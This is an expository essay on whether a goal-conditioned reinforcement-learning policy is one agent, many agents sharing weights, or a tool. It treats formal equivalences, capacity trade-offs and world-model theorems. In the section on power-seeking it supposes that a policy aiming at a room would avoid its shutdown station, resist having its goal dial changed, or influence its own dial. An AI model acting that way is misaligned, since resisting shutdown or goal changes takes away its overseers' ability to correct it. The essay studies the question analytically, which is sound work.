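# Whether a Goal-Conditioned Policy Is One Agent or a Family of Agents

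## Goal-conditioned policies and three ways to read them

A goal-conditioned policy is a decision rule, today usually a trained neural network, that takes a goal as part of its input and selects actions that tend to achieve it. The same network behaves differently when given a different goal. Robots that accept a target position and language models that carry out written instructions both work this way. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

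Researchers in that field routinely call such a network "an agent", and the choice of word makes little difference for engineering purposes. It matters more in the debate over whether capable AI systems will seek power, because the usual argument starts from an agent that has a goal. A network that pursues one goal in the morning and an incompatible one in the afternoon might be one agent with a very general aim, many agents that share their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or a tool whose user has all the goals.

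### States, actions, rewards and goals

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the learner observes the state s of the world, perhaps incompletely, and takes an action a. One step later the world enters a new state and the learner receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the rule that maps what the learner observes to what it does. Since a policy may randomise, it is usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) gives the examples of a game, where the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and a race, where it might be −1 per time step so that a faster finish scores higher.

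The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Each reward is usually multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, once for every step of delay. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

In this basic set-up the task sits entirely in the reward, and a different task calls for a different policy. A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), has a second input g, the goal input, and the reward depends on g as well. Watanabe, Strong and Eldar (2022), in *SHIRO*, describe the training loop. At the start of each episode the training procedure draws a goal from a distribution p(g). At every step the policy chooses an action in the light of both the state and the goal, and the environment returns a new state and a reward that measures progress towards that particular goal. A common choice of reward is 1 when the state comes close enough to the goal and 0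 otherwise. Training then tries to maximise the expected return averaged over goals:

J(π) = Σ_g p(g) · E[ R(s₀, g) + γ R(s₁, g) + γ² R(s₂, g) + … ]

The expectation E is over episodes in which the policy acts with g as its goal input. For a continuous range of goals, an integral replaces the sum. The formula is standard. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Normalizing Flows* (2026) uses it for policies that learn from a stored dataset, where any state of the world can be a goal.

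Fixing the goal input of a goal-conditioned policy at a single value g gives an ordinary policy, called a member policy and written π_g. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) accordingly defines a goal-conditioned policy as a map that yields a policy for each goal.

### From one policy per goal to one network

Training one learner for many goals goes back to Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, which was motivated by a delivery robot that receives a new destination from time to time. A companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, explains the method. The learner keeps a table with an entry for every combination of situation, action and goal. Each entry estimates how many steps the robot will need to reach the goal if it starts with that action and acts well afterwards. The policy takes the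 action with the lowest estimate for the current situation and goal. After each move the learner can update the entries for all goals, because the result of an action doesn't depend on which goal the robot is pursuing. With these extra updates, the method learned to reach changing goals with about a tenth of the data needed by ordinary Q-learning, the standard method of the time. The drawback is that the table grows with the square of the number of situations.

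The 2011 Horde architecture made the separate learners explicit. Sutton and colleagues ran it on a small wheeled robot with many sensors. A large number of "demons" learned in parallel, each with its own policy and reward function. Some learned to predict sensor readings and others learned to achieve goals. Only one policy could drive the robot at a time, so each demon learned from whatever experience matched the policy it was learning about. Sutton and colleagues describe "an overall agent" composed of sub-agents and also call each demon an independent reinforcement-learning agent, without choosing between one agent and many.

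Four years later, *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the collection of demons with a single function. A value function estimates the return a learner can expect from a given state. This one, V(s, g; θ), also takes the goal as an input, and one set of parameters θ serves all goals. Schaul and colleagues describe the result as an "infinite Horde" in a single object. The function can also generalise to new goals. In a maze of four rooms, they trained it only on goals in three of the rooms, and the policy derived from it could then reach goals in the fourth. Training had included the fourth room's squares as states, though never as goals, and the function represented states and goals with the same features, which gave it a basis for generalising. Still, the network now contained member policies for goals that nobody had trained it to reach,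 which a store of separately trained policies could not have supplied.

The notation π(a | s, g) does not establish that Horde held many agents and its successor holds one. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any set of separate policies can be written as one goal-conditioned policy that takes a policy's number as its goal input and looks up the matching entry. A single conditioned system can also produce separate policies. Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies*, trained a network that outputs the complete weights of a new policy network for each command, and the new network then acts on its own. (Their commands specify a desired return rather than a destination.) Whether π(a | s, g) stands for one agent or many therefore depends on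 facts about the system that the notation leaves out.

The definition does not restrict goals to places. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that researchers usually take goals from the set of states but sometimes express them in natural language, and Colas and colleagues list sentences such as "put the cylinder in the drawer" among the goals that trained policies have followed. A language model that works from a written instruction also fits the definition. Its state is the text so far, including any tool output; its actions are the words and commands it produces; and its goal input is the instruction. A robot can have a separate channel for its goal, whereas a language model receives its instruction and observations in one stream of text and has to distinguish them. A company can also run many copies of one model at once, each on a different instruction.

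### A robot at a junction

A small example makes the three readings easier to compare. A robot stands at a junction with two doors. The left door leads to its shutdown station, where it switches off and the episode ends. The right door leads to a hall, from which the robot can enter a red room or a blue room. The goal input is a dial on the robot's back with the settings "shutdown", "red" and "blue".

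During training, the designers set the dial at random before each episode, choosing each of the three settings with equal probability. The episode ends when the robot reaches the place that matches the dial, which earns it a reward of 1. Suppose γ is 0.9. The station is one step away and either room is two, so a robot that always follows its dial by the shortest route earns 0.9 on shutdown episodes and 0.81 on the others, an average of 0.84. A robot that ignored the dial could do no better than go left every time, which earns 0.9 on a third of the episodes and nothing on the rest, an average of 0.30. This difference in reward pushes training towards a network that uses the dial.

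The trained network has three member policies. With the dial at "shutdown", it goes left. With the dial at "red" or "blue", it goes right and then into the room of that color.

### The three readings

On the single-agent reading, the whole network is one agent whose meta-goal is to satisfy whatever the dial specifies. The best short reason for this is that training produced one set of weights by raising one number, the average of 0.84, which measures how well the network follows the dial, not how well it reaches any particular destination. A taxi driver who goes to the airport at nine and the hospital at ten is still one driver with one job. This reading is also common in theoretical work. *General agents contain world models* (2025) treats the entire goal-conditioned policy as the agent, and defines an optimal policy as one that maximises the chance of success on every goal in a given set.

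The family reading holds that each member policy is a separate agent with its own goal, and that these agents happen to share weights. If someone welded the dial at "red" and painted over it, a visitor who then watched the robot would see a machine that heads for the red room, and would have no use for the idea that it "really" wants to satisfy a dial. Since Cifuentes defines a goal-conditioned policy so that each fixed goal yields a complete policy, the welded robot has everything an ordinary single-goal robot has. The average score also splits into one term per setting, and the term for "red" depends only on what the robot does at that setting. The taxi driver is a weaker comparison than it looks, because a driver has lasting concerns outside the cab, such as earning wages and getting home, and these make the driver one agent across many trips. Whether the network has anything comparable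 is still an open question.

On the tool reading, the network has no goals. The goal belongs to whoever turns the dial, much as the wish to reach the fourth floor belongs to the passenger in a lift. In the standard training set-up, as Colas and colleagues describe it, the experimenter chooses the goals and supplies the reward functions that define success. They also quote a definition from psychology of a goal as a mental representation of something that an organism "is committed to approach or avoid". A robot that stops heading for the red room as soon as someone turns the dial shows little sign of commitment.

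For language models, *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) supports the tool reading. It describes a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data) in its basic form as a stateless device that maps inputs to outputs, without persistence or goals. But it adds that an agent appears once engineers embed the model in a loop that perceives, reasons, acts and accumulates memory. On this account, the bare network is a tool, while the larger system pursues a goal of its own accord once it has one. The tool reading of a network therefore does not automatically apply to the products people build with it.

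The three readings may only be three ways of describing the same policy. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues for something close to this. To decide whether a system is an agent, an observer must first choose where its boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting, and these choices are to some degree arbitrary. The paper's running example is a thermostat, whose boundary and goal can each be specified in several ways. Similarly, if the junction robot's boundary includes the dial, the goal is inside the system, and if it doesn't, the goal is one more thing the system senses. The paper does not conclude that all frames are equally good. It leaves open how to choose between them, and mentions predictive power as one possible standard. That seems the right test here, provided that the readings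 lead to different predictions in some cases.

### Why it matters who has the goal

They might in the argument that capable AI systems will seek power. Steve Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent ultimately wants, it will usually get more of it if it continues to exist, keeps its present goal and controls more resources. A sufficiently capable agent will notice this and therefore tend to protect itself, resist changes to its goal and acquire resources, even if nobody gave it those aims. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), developed the idea into a longer argument about systems that plan in pursuit of objectives and understand how power would help those plans. If people have strong incentives to build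 such systems, and it is hard to give them objectives that never favour taking power from humans, some of them may try to do so, possibly with catastrophic results. Other researchers have turned the claim that "most goals" favour such means into theorems.

Every step of this argument refers to an agent and its goal, so how it applies to the junction robot depends on what we count as the agent and what we count as its goal. When the dial is at "red", a robot that enters the shutdown station can't go on to reach the red room. On the family reading, the agent whose goal is the red room therefore has a reason to avoid the station and, if it is clever enough, a reason to stop people from changing the dial. The agent whose goal is "shutdown" has no reason to avoid the station. On the single-agent reading, going to the station when the dial is at "shutdown" is a success. Whether the agent would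 object to someone changing the dial depends on whether its meta-goal covers the setting at the start of the episode, the setting at each moment, or all the settings it might receive in future. On the tool reading, the robot has no goal of its own, so the argument applies to the person at the dial, who may want power for the usual human reasons and can use the robot to help get it.

On all three readings, the robot goes left for "shutdown" and right for the colours in the situations it was trained on. The readings differ on a case that training didn't include, in which the robot is halfway down the hall with its dial at "red" and someone reaches out to turn the dial to "shutdown".

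## One decision problem or many: the formal equivalence and where it fails

Counting tasks doesn't settle whether a goal-conditioned policy is one agent or several, because the standard formal definition of a task in reinforcement learning lets us describe the junction robot as facing either one task or three. A goal-conditioned policy solves a collection of small problems and also a single larger one, and under fairly ordinary conditions the best solution is the same under both descriptions. The two readings can differ only when one of those conditions fails.

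### Rewriting many problems as one

The formal object is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards R(s, a), a discount factor, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

With the dial at "red", the robot faces an MDP that gives a reward of 1 for entering the red room. Turning the dial to "blue" moves the reward to the blue room but leaves the building and the motors the same. Colas and colleagues define the multi-goal problem as a set of MDPs like these, which differ only in their reward functions.

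To turn the set into one MDP, put the dial into the state. The new state is the pair (s, g), so "at the junction with the dial at red" and "at the junction with the dial at blue" count as two different states. The robot has five places to be (the junction, the station, the hall and the two rooms) and three dial settings, which makes fifteen states. The new transition rule moves the robot as before and leaves the dial alone:

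P̃((s′, g′) | (s, g), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if g′ = g, and 0 otherwise

The new reward is R̃((s, g), a) = R(s, a, g), and each episode starts by drawing g from p(g). A policy for the new MDP chooses an action based on the pair (s, g), so it is the goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g). Its expected return is the average J(π) that training already increases.

*Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) uses the same rule for goals that never move. Purves, Liò and Cangea (2022), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary*, use the conversion because any existing reinforcement learning algorithm can handle the problem once the goal is part of the state. They require the reward to agree with the goal, meaning that for every goal, the actions with the highest discounted return must be exactly those that reach it in the fewest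 steps. The junction robot's reward meets this condition because each extra step multiplies the return by 0.9, but a reward that also included a bonus for smooth driving might not.

Conversely, a learner that can see which of K contexts it is in can simply learn K separate models, as *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015) points out.

### Why the best policy is the same either way

Write J_g(π_g) for the expected return of the member policy π_g on episodes with goal g. With the dial fixed for the whole episode, the average splits into one term per goal:

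J(π) = Σ_g p(g) · J_g(π_g)

Suppose that every goal has positive probability, p(g) > 0, and that the policy can respond to each goal in any way, regardless of how it responds to the others. Then π maximises J exactly when every π_g maximises J_g.

If every term is as large as it can be, so is the sum. Conversely, suppose that π has the highest possible J but its red member policy isn't the best available for the red room. Replacing only that member policy with a better one, π′_red, raises J by p(red) · [J_red(π′_red) − J_red(π_red)], which is positive. This contradicts the assumption that J was already as high as possible, so the red member policy must be the best available. The same argument applies to every other goal.

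The junction robot gets the best possible score at each setting. If the designers had set the dial to "shutdown" in 98 episodes out of 100, its average would have been about 0.90 instead of 0.84, but the optimal policy would not have changed.

The separation also holds state by state. Let V(s, g) be the best return obtainable from state s with goal g. It satisfies

V(s, g) = max_a [ R(s, a, g) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, g) ]

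and the same g appears on both sides. Red values depend on other red values and never on blue ones. The fifteen-state problem is three five-state problems side by side.

Someone who watched a perfectly trained robot for a year therefore couldn't tell whether one agent was maximising the average score or three agents were each maximising their own. The fact that a single MDP covers all the goals is weak evidence for a single agent, because the same method would combine a chess program and a thermostat into one decision problem, with a label for whichever is running. We can also split the problem by goal, but this is weak evidence for many agents, since we can split any policy by any feature that stays the same for an episode, such as the day of the week.

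Game theorists have faced this ambiguity since the 1960s. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, studied games whose players don't know one another's payoffs. In his model, a lottery gives each player a "type" that determines that player's payoffs, and the player sees it before acting. Harsanyi listed two equivalent versions of such a game, one with the original players and another, the "Selten game", with a separate player for each possible type of each original player. Lecture notes from Ohio State University likewise suggest thinking of two types of one player as two different players. Brown University's *Bayesian Games* (2025) proves that when every player follows a strategy that is best on average before the types are known, each strategy is also best for each type afterwards, and vice versa. As with the robot, this works because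 a strategy can prescribe an unrelated action for each type.

### When the system sets its own dial

So far, the goal has come from outside the system. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks how a system might choose its own goals, and treats that choice as a separate decision problem. The lower level is a goal-conditioned problem in which the reward is 1 in the state the system has chosen as its goal and 0 elsewhere. The upper level is a "meta-MDP" whose state combines the current goal with any internal facts relevant to choosing a goal, and whose actions are choices of goal. Gershman calls its value function, which scores those choices, a subjective function. His candidate for the score is expected prediction error, roughly the amount by which a goal will turn out better than the system currently estimates. This is zero for a goal the system has mastered, so the system moves on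 to something it can't yet do.

This seems to suit the single-agent reading, since a chooser on top persists while the goals below it change. But Gershman remarks that one can rewrite any meta-MDP as a flat MDP with a larger state. For instance, hunger seems internal to an animal, but a modeller can treat it as part of the environment, and can do the same with the current goal.

Keeping two levels saves computation because, once the goal is set, the system can look for a good policy in a much smaller space of states. However, it may persist with a goal that has stopped being promising, as people also do. A robot that has chosen the red room and finds the door stuck may go on pushing, whereas a planner working on the flat problem would reconsider the blue room at every step. Gershman adds that this stubbornness can be useful when many goals compete for attention, or when computation or reward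 is scarce. The two forms describe the same problem, but a system with limited computing time may behave differently depending on which one it uses.

Watanabe and colleagues draw the boundary in another place. Their simulated robots have a high-level policy that issues a new sub-goal every ten steps and a low-level, goal-conditioned policy that tries to reach it. To train the high-level policy by standard methods, the researchers count the low-level one as part of the environment. This is reasonable as long as the low-level policy changes slowly. If an update changes no action probability by more than ε, the transition probabilities that the high-level policy faces over c steps change by at most 2εc, which is 0.2 when ε is 0.01 and c is 10. In the high-level policy's decision problem, the goal-conditioned network is part of the machinery, much like the motors. This is about as close as the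 mathematics comes to the tool reading.

### When one network can't be best at everything

The proof assumed that the policy could respond to each goal independently of the others, that the goal stayed the same for the whole episode, and that every goal had some chance of coming up in training. Real systems can violate all three assumptions.

The proof replaced the red member policy and left the others unchanged, which is easy in a lookup table. In a neural network, the same weights produce every member policy, so a change that improves one policy can make another worse. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) notes that two tasks may require opposite actions in the same state, such as a left turn and a right turn, even though they share the same physics. A large enough network can learn both responses, but a small one may have to compromise.

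Suppose that the robot's network is small and that training can reach only three versions of its weights, called A, B and C. One version has to serve both rooms. (Leave the shutdown station and the discounting aside.)

| Weights | Success rate, red | Success rate, blue | Average if p(red) = 0.5 | Average if p(red) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
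| C | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.575 | 0.35 |

When the two goals are equally common, B has the best average. When four episodes in five are red, A has the best average, and choosing it over B lowers success on blue from 0.7 to 0.3. B is best only when p(red) is between about 0.38 and 0.57. A network with room for both skills would score 0.9 on red and 0.95 on blue, and p(red) would not affect which policy is best.

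Training trades one goal against the other at a rate set by p(g). At p(red) = 0.8, a percentage point of success on red is worth four on blue. Moving from A to B loses 30 points on red and gains 40 on blue, which is worthwhile at one to one but not at four to one. Reward size affects the rate in the same way. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* that tasks with higher rewards produce stronger training signals and so get implicit priority. If the blue room gave a reward of 4 instead of 1, B would be best again at p(red) = 0.8.

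Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, worked out the general pattern for two-layer linear networks. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, all the tasks can reach their best scores at once, and the weight that training puts on each task doesn't matter. They add that this holds for other networks that are wide enough. In a narrower network, the tasks compete for capacity and the weights determine the compromise between them.

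Independent agents would not accept these terms. An agent that cares only about the red room could get 0.9 from its own network, but under B it gets 0.6 while somebody else benefits. It has no reason to care how often people ask for the blue room. If two such agents had to share a network, they would bargain. The best-known theory of how they should settle is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the option with the largest product of the players' gains. Each gain is measured from a "disagreement point", which *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) defines as the fallback outcome each player receives without an agreement. If the fallback is no success, the products are 0.27 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.19 for C. The agents therefore settle on B whatever p(red) is, whereas training switches to A when p(red) reaches 0.8. If each agent can instead leave and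 train its own network, reaching 0.9 or 0.95, no version makes both better off, so they make no deal.

One could try to close the gap by giving the players unequal power, as in the weighted solution that *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) sets out. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A wins again. But it isn't obvious why an agent should have more bargaining power just because people call on it more often. There are also compromises that no weighted average can select. If B's success rates are lowered to 0.5 and 0.6, equal bargainers still choose it, with a product of 0.30, but A or C has a better average at every value of p(red). Hu and colleagues proved that weighted sums generally miss some balanced solutions of this kind.

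### Whether the trade belongs to the policy

When the robot was trained at p(red) = 0.8, the learning algorithm moved the weights towards A, giving up most of the robot's success on blue to raise the average. This does not show that the robot is a single agent that cares about the average, because the finished robot never makes that comparison. With its dial at "blue", it fails seven times in ten, and it never has an action available that would help red episodes at the expense of blue ones. A family doctor knows less about hearts than a cardiologist does, largely because of how a medical school divided up the hours, and this is weak evidence of how much the doctor cares about hearts. The robot's failures on blue are similarly weak evidence of how much it cares about blue.

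We also can't tell from the weights which bargain produced them. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method in which each task is a player and the Nash solution determines each update to the weights. A robot that reached B through a method of this kind could have exactly the same weights as one that reached B through ordinary averaging at p(red) = 0.5. Calling the first a pair of agents under a treaty and the second a single agent would describe their histories but predict nothing about what either does next. The trade therefore seems to belong to the training process, at least when the policy receives its goal as input.

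A trade does belong to the policy if the policy makes it while acting. Suppose dirt covers the dial, so "red" and "blue" look the same. *When to ASK* (2026) describes the general case, in which two contexts can produce the same observation and the policy can't always tell which one it is in. The robot still has to enter one room or the other. If it learned with a dirty dial at p(red) = 0.8, it will choose red, so the frequency now affects what it does within an episode.

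Even this doesn't rule out the family reading. A defender can count agents by what the robot sees instead of what the designers drew, and add an agent for the dirty dial, whose goal is a bet on red. This restores the equivalence, but the family now includes an agent that nobody intended to create.

### How short of room real networks are

The capacity argument applies only when a network has too few parameters for its tasks, and this seems to matter less as networks grow. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) describes the problem in a network whose tasks share all the core parameters. Each task has a gradient, the direction in which it would push the weights. When two tasks' gradients oppose each other, an update that helps one task harms the other, and the network ends up with a poor compromise. Nauman and colleagues measured these conflicts on simulated humanoid robots and found that they became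 rarer as the number of parameters rose. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, compared a plain network with architectures designed to divide parameters among tasks. On sets of 10 and 50 robot-arm tasks, the plain network matched or beat these architectures when it had as many parameters, though adding more brought diminishing returns.

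Nauman and colleagues also found that their shared networks outperformed strong networks trained on one task at a time. This undercuts the bargaining example. If an agent does better in a shared network than it would alone, it has a selfish reason to share, so weight sharing between goals no longer counts against the family reading. But the result is an average over tasks, so sharing may still have hurt performance on some of them.

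In language models, how much learning one subject disturbs another depends largely on the training method. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one subject at a time and tested it on mathematics, science, logic and code. Supervised fine-tuning on science, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers, raised its science score from 34.9% to 43.5% but cut its logic score from 31% to 10%. Reinforcement learning on science raised the science score to 48.5% and left logic at 31%. The weight changes that reinforcement learning made for different subjects were almost perpendicular, so learning one subject barely disturbed another.

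Performance in logic probably collapsed because the science-only training did nothing to preserve it, not because the network lacked capacity. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on a mixture of all four subjects, it improved slightly on every one.

### Goals that move and goals that training left out

If the dial can turn during an episode, the equation for V(s, g) no longer separates by goal. The right-hand side becomes an average over the goals that might come next, so the red values depend on the shutdown values. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) distinguishes contexts that stay fixed for an episode, contexts that change by themselves, and contexts that change in response to the state or the learner's actions. A robot that can influence its own dial may have a reason to do so, and that reason depends on whose return counts.

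The remaining assumption was that p(g) > 0. A goal that never comes up in training contributes nothing to J, so every way of responding to it is equally optimal. Suppose the building also has a green room and the dial has a "green" setting that the designers never used. The robot scores 0.84 in training whether, at that setting, it would head for the green room, go to the red room, or spin on the spot at the junction.

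On the single-agent reading, the obvious guess is that the robot will try for the green room, since the dial specifies it. The family reading gives less basis for a guess, because training never shaped an agent for the green room. The maze network of Schaul and colleagues, which reached goals in a room where it had never had one, fits the single-agent guess. But a network that had only learned to move so that its present features became more like the goal's would also reach those goals, and it isn't clear that such a rule amounts to wanting to follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, separates generalising to new states within one problem from generalising across problems. If the goal is part of the state, that distinction disappears, and the green dial setting is just another unfamiliar state.

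Training also misses some combinations of familiar goals and places. The robot often crossed the hall in training, and its dial was often set to "shutdown", but once it had learned to go left for "shutdown", it was almost never in the hall with that setting. If someone turns the dial to "shutdown" while the robot is in the hall, a training score of 0.84 gives almost no information about what the robot will do next.

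## What the network keeps the same across goals

Suppose a robot is in the hall when its dial turns to "shutdown". It can find its way back to the station only if it can use what it learned about the hall on trips to the coloured rooms, and three unrelated habits would not let it do that. If the network instead has one store of knowledge about the building, and every member policy uses it, this seems like a reason to treat the member policies as one agent with one set of beliefs.

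A theorem from 2025 proves that any policy that is good enough at enough goals contains an accurate model of its environment. This does little to strengthen the case, because the theorem is about the policy as a whole and holds even if the member policies have nothing in common. Studies of trained networks are more informative. They have found that networks share a great deal across goals, but also that some goals depend on more than the goal input.

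### How choices reveal a world model

Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt proved the theorem in *General agents contain world models*. Their environment is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and some series of actions leads from any state to any other. The policy sees the whole state and does not randomise. (A shutdown station that the robot could never leave would violate these conditions, so the theorem covers the junction robot only if something switches it back on.)

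Goals are built from simple conditions, such as being in the red room, that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence is a list of conditions to meet in order. An either-or goal consists of several sequences, and completing any one counts as success. For example, a maintenance robot might have to carry out a series of repairs or else find an engineer. The goal depth n is the number of conditions in the longest sequence.

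For every goal of depth n or less, a policy with failure rate δ must have at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance of success. If the best policy succeeds 70% of the time and δ is 0.1, this policy must succeed at least 63% of the time.

Given such a policy, with n greater than 1, an algorithm can estimate every transition probability P(s′ | s, a) just by observing what the policy does when given different goals. Writing P for the true probability and P̂ for the estimate, the error satisfies

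|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose the door of the red room sticks, so that a push opens it with probability 0.7, and the robot can return and try again. The algorithm gives the robot an either-or goal: beep first and then get through at most k times in ten pushes, or flash a light first and then get through more than k times. The robot's first action commits it to one alternative. At k = 6, the chance of getting through at most six times is 35%, so a perfect policy flashes. At k = 7, the chance of getting through at most seven times is 62%, so it beeps. The policy switches at the median number of successes. The algorithm subtracts a half from the median and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 0.65 for the door's probability of opening. With a hundred pushes, the policy switches at k = 70 and the estimate is 0.695.

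Ten pushes correspond to a depth of 21, where the bound for a perfect policy is 0.145. At a depth of 201, that bound falls to 0.046. Greater depth can also offset a lower success rate, so a policy that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate at depth 201 has the same bound as a perfect policy at depth 21.

Richens and his co-authors tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of experience. With goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents to 0.066 for the most experienced. With goals of depth 600, the error for the most experienced agents was 0.031. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee, but the method still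 worked because the average failure rate was low. The agents planned with an explicit model that the algorithm had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover an existing model, but not that a network trained without a model will form one.

The paper also proves that a world model is necessary only for goals with several steps. If every goal concerns the very next state, an optimal policy must select the action with the best chance of success, but this doesn't require an estimate of that chance. For example, if all actions lead to the red room with equal probability, any choice is optimal whether that probability is 0.01 or 0.99, so the probability can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

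Cifuentes extended the theorem to policies that randomise, as long as δ is below one half. A policy that tossed a fair coin at every either-or goal would fail at most half the time and would reveal nothing. The theorem also holds when the policy can't observe the full state, even if a robot can't tell any of its rooms apart. Because these goals have no time limit, moving at random after the first action is as good as anything else, so only the first choice requires knowledge of the probabilities. The goals still refer to the true states, so a robot could achieve one without being able to tell that it had. If they referred to observations instead, an optimal policy might not need the probabilities.

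Cifuentes also simplified the goals. "At most seven times in ten" combines a huge number of sequences, one for each order of successes and failures. Each of his goals allows only two sequences, such as several successes in a row or several failures in a row. At the sticking door, a perfect policy chooses three successes in a row (34% likely) over a single failure (30%), but chooses a single failure over four successes in a row (24%). These two choices are enough to show that the probability of success is between 0.68 and 0.72. For policies that don't randomise, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

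### A cupboard full of policies

The algorithm recovers the model by comparing different member policies, never from a single one. Each value of k is a different goal input, so it selects a different member, and the algorithm uses only that member's first action. A flash at k = 6 means roughly that the door opens more than six times in ten, and comparing this choice with those of other members gives the estimate of 0.65.

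The theorem would therefore hold even if the members shared nothing. Imagine eleven separate robots, one for each value of k from 0 to 10. Each has learned a single response, to beep or to flash, and none has any estimate of how badly the door sticks. Together they still formally count as a goal-conditioned policy, since a lookup table counts as one. The algorithm would recover 0.65 from them just as it would from a single network. In this sense, a policy "contains" a world model if its choices across goals carry enough information to reconstruct one. *General agents contain world models* states that the theorem does not show that the policy uses the model, for example to plan.

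The proofs require competence on only a modest number of goals for each transition, and a network could store a separate policy for each of those. It plausibly couldn't do this for every possible goal, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A network of fixed size that handles most of them would have to reuse something, and the layout of the building is the obvious thing to reuse. But this argument rests on the size of the network, and the theorem adds little to it.

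There is direct evidence that some networks plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a network that learned a box-pushing puzzle without being given a model of its environment. The researchers located representations of the network's plans and replaced them. When they replaced the plan for its own route, the network followed the new one in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they edited, compared with about 30% for control edits. Edits to its plans for the boxes worked in 56% to 81% of cases. This network had only one kind of goal, so we can't infer from this result whether policies for different goals would share a planner.

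If they do share a model, it may be accurate only in places. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that if a policy looks only at the current state and the goal, does not randomise and is not optimal, then no failure rate below 1 holds for it at every depth. They therefore certify each transition separately, by checking the policy on goals that depend only on that transition. In a maze with 625 states, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay at certified transitions. When the task used a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, the agent often got stuck in loops. Similarly, the junction robot could have an excellent model of the way to the red room and a poor one of the way back to the station.

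### Shared beliefs and separate aims

Even if all three member policies use the same accurate model of the building, sharing those beliefs isn't enough to make them one agent. Two hikers can share a map and walk to different huts, and sharing the map gives neither a reason to help the other. But a single agent can also have several goals, as when a hiker wants both to reach a hut and to see a lake, so the policies' different goals aren't enough to make them separate agents.

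A defender of the single-agent reading could reply that the member policies share much more than a map. Each hiker has private memories and can learn things the other doesn't know, but whatever the network learns on red episodes can also change what the blue policy does. If the policies really have a common store of knowledge, any fact available to one is available to all. We normally find such complete access only within one mind, so it seems fair to speak of one believer.

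But the argument about power-seeking depends on what the agent wants. A chess program that plays against itself can use the same network for both sides, so White and Black know the same things about chess. It still makes sense to explain White's moves by White's aim of winning and Black's by the opposite aim. The same holds for the robot. If the red policy has reason to avoid the shutdown station, learning more about the station won't remove that reason, and may make the robot better at avoiding it.

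The member policies would be united in their aims as well only if each one also favored actions that help the others succeed. For instance, with its dial at "red", the robot might take a longer route to avoid blocking the door to the blue room, even though this makes no difference to the current episode. A shared model would let the robot predict that blocking the door would cause trouble later, but would not give it a reason to avoid doing so.

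### How much of the network is specific to one goal

In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) measured how much the policies in a network share weights. They studied networks that steer towards whichever object the goal input specifies. For each target, they searched for a small set of weights that could reproduce the full network's value estimates, then compared the sets.

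In a simple grid world, 96.8% of the weights in use were common to every target and 1.6% were specific to one target. In an underwater simulator, the figures were 98.2% and 1.5%. Between 81% and 85% of the target-specific weights connected the goal input to the first hidden layer.

That last finding is due in large part to how the researchers encoded the goal. Each target had its own input, which was 1 when the robot was looking for that target and 0 otherwise. A weight attached to an input of 0 has no effect, so these weights were almost bound to be target-specific. The other target-specific weights make up only about 0.3% of the weights in use in the grid world and 0.2% underwater.

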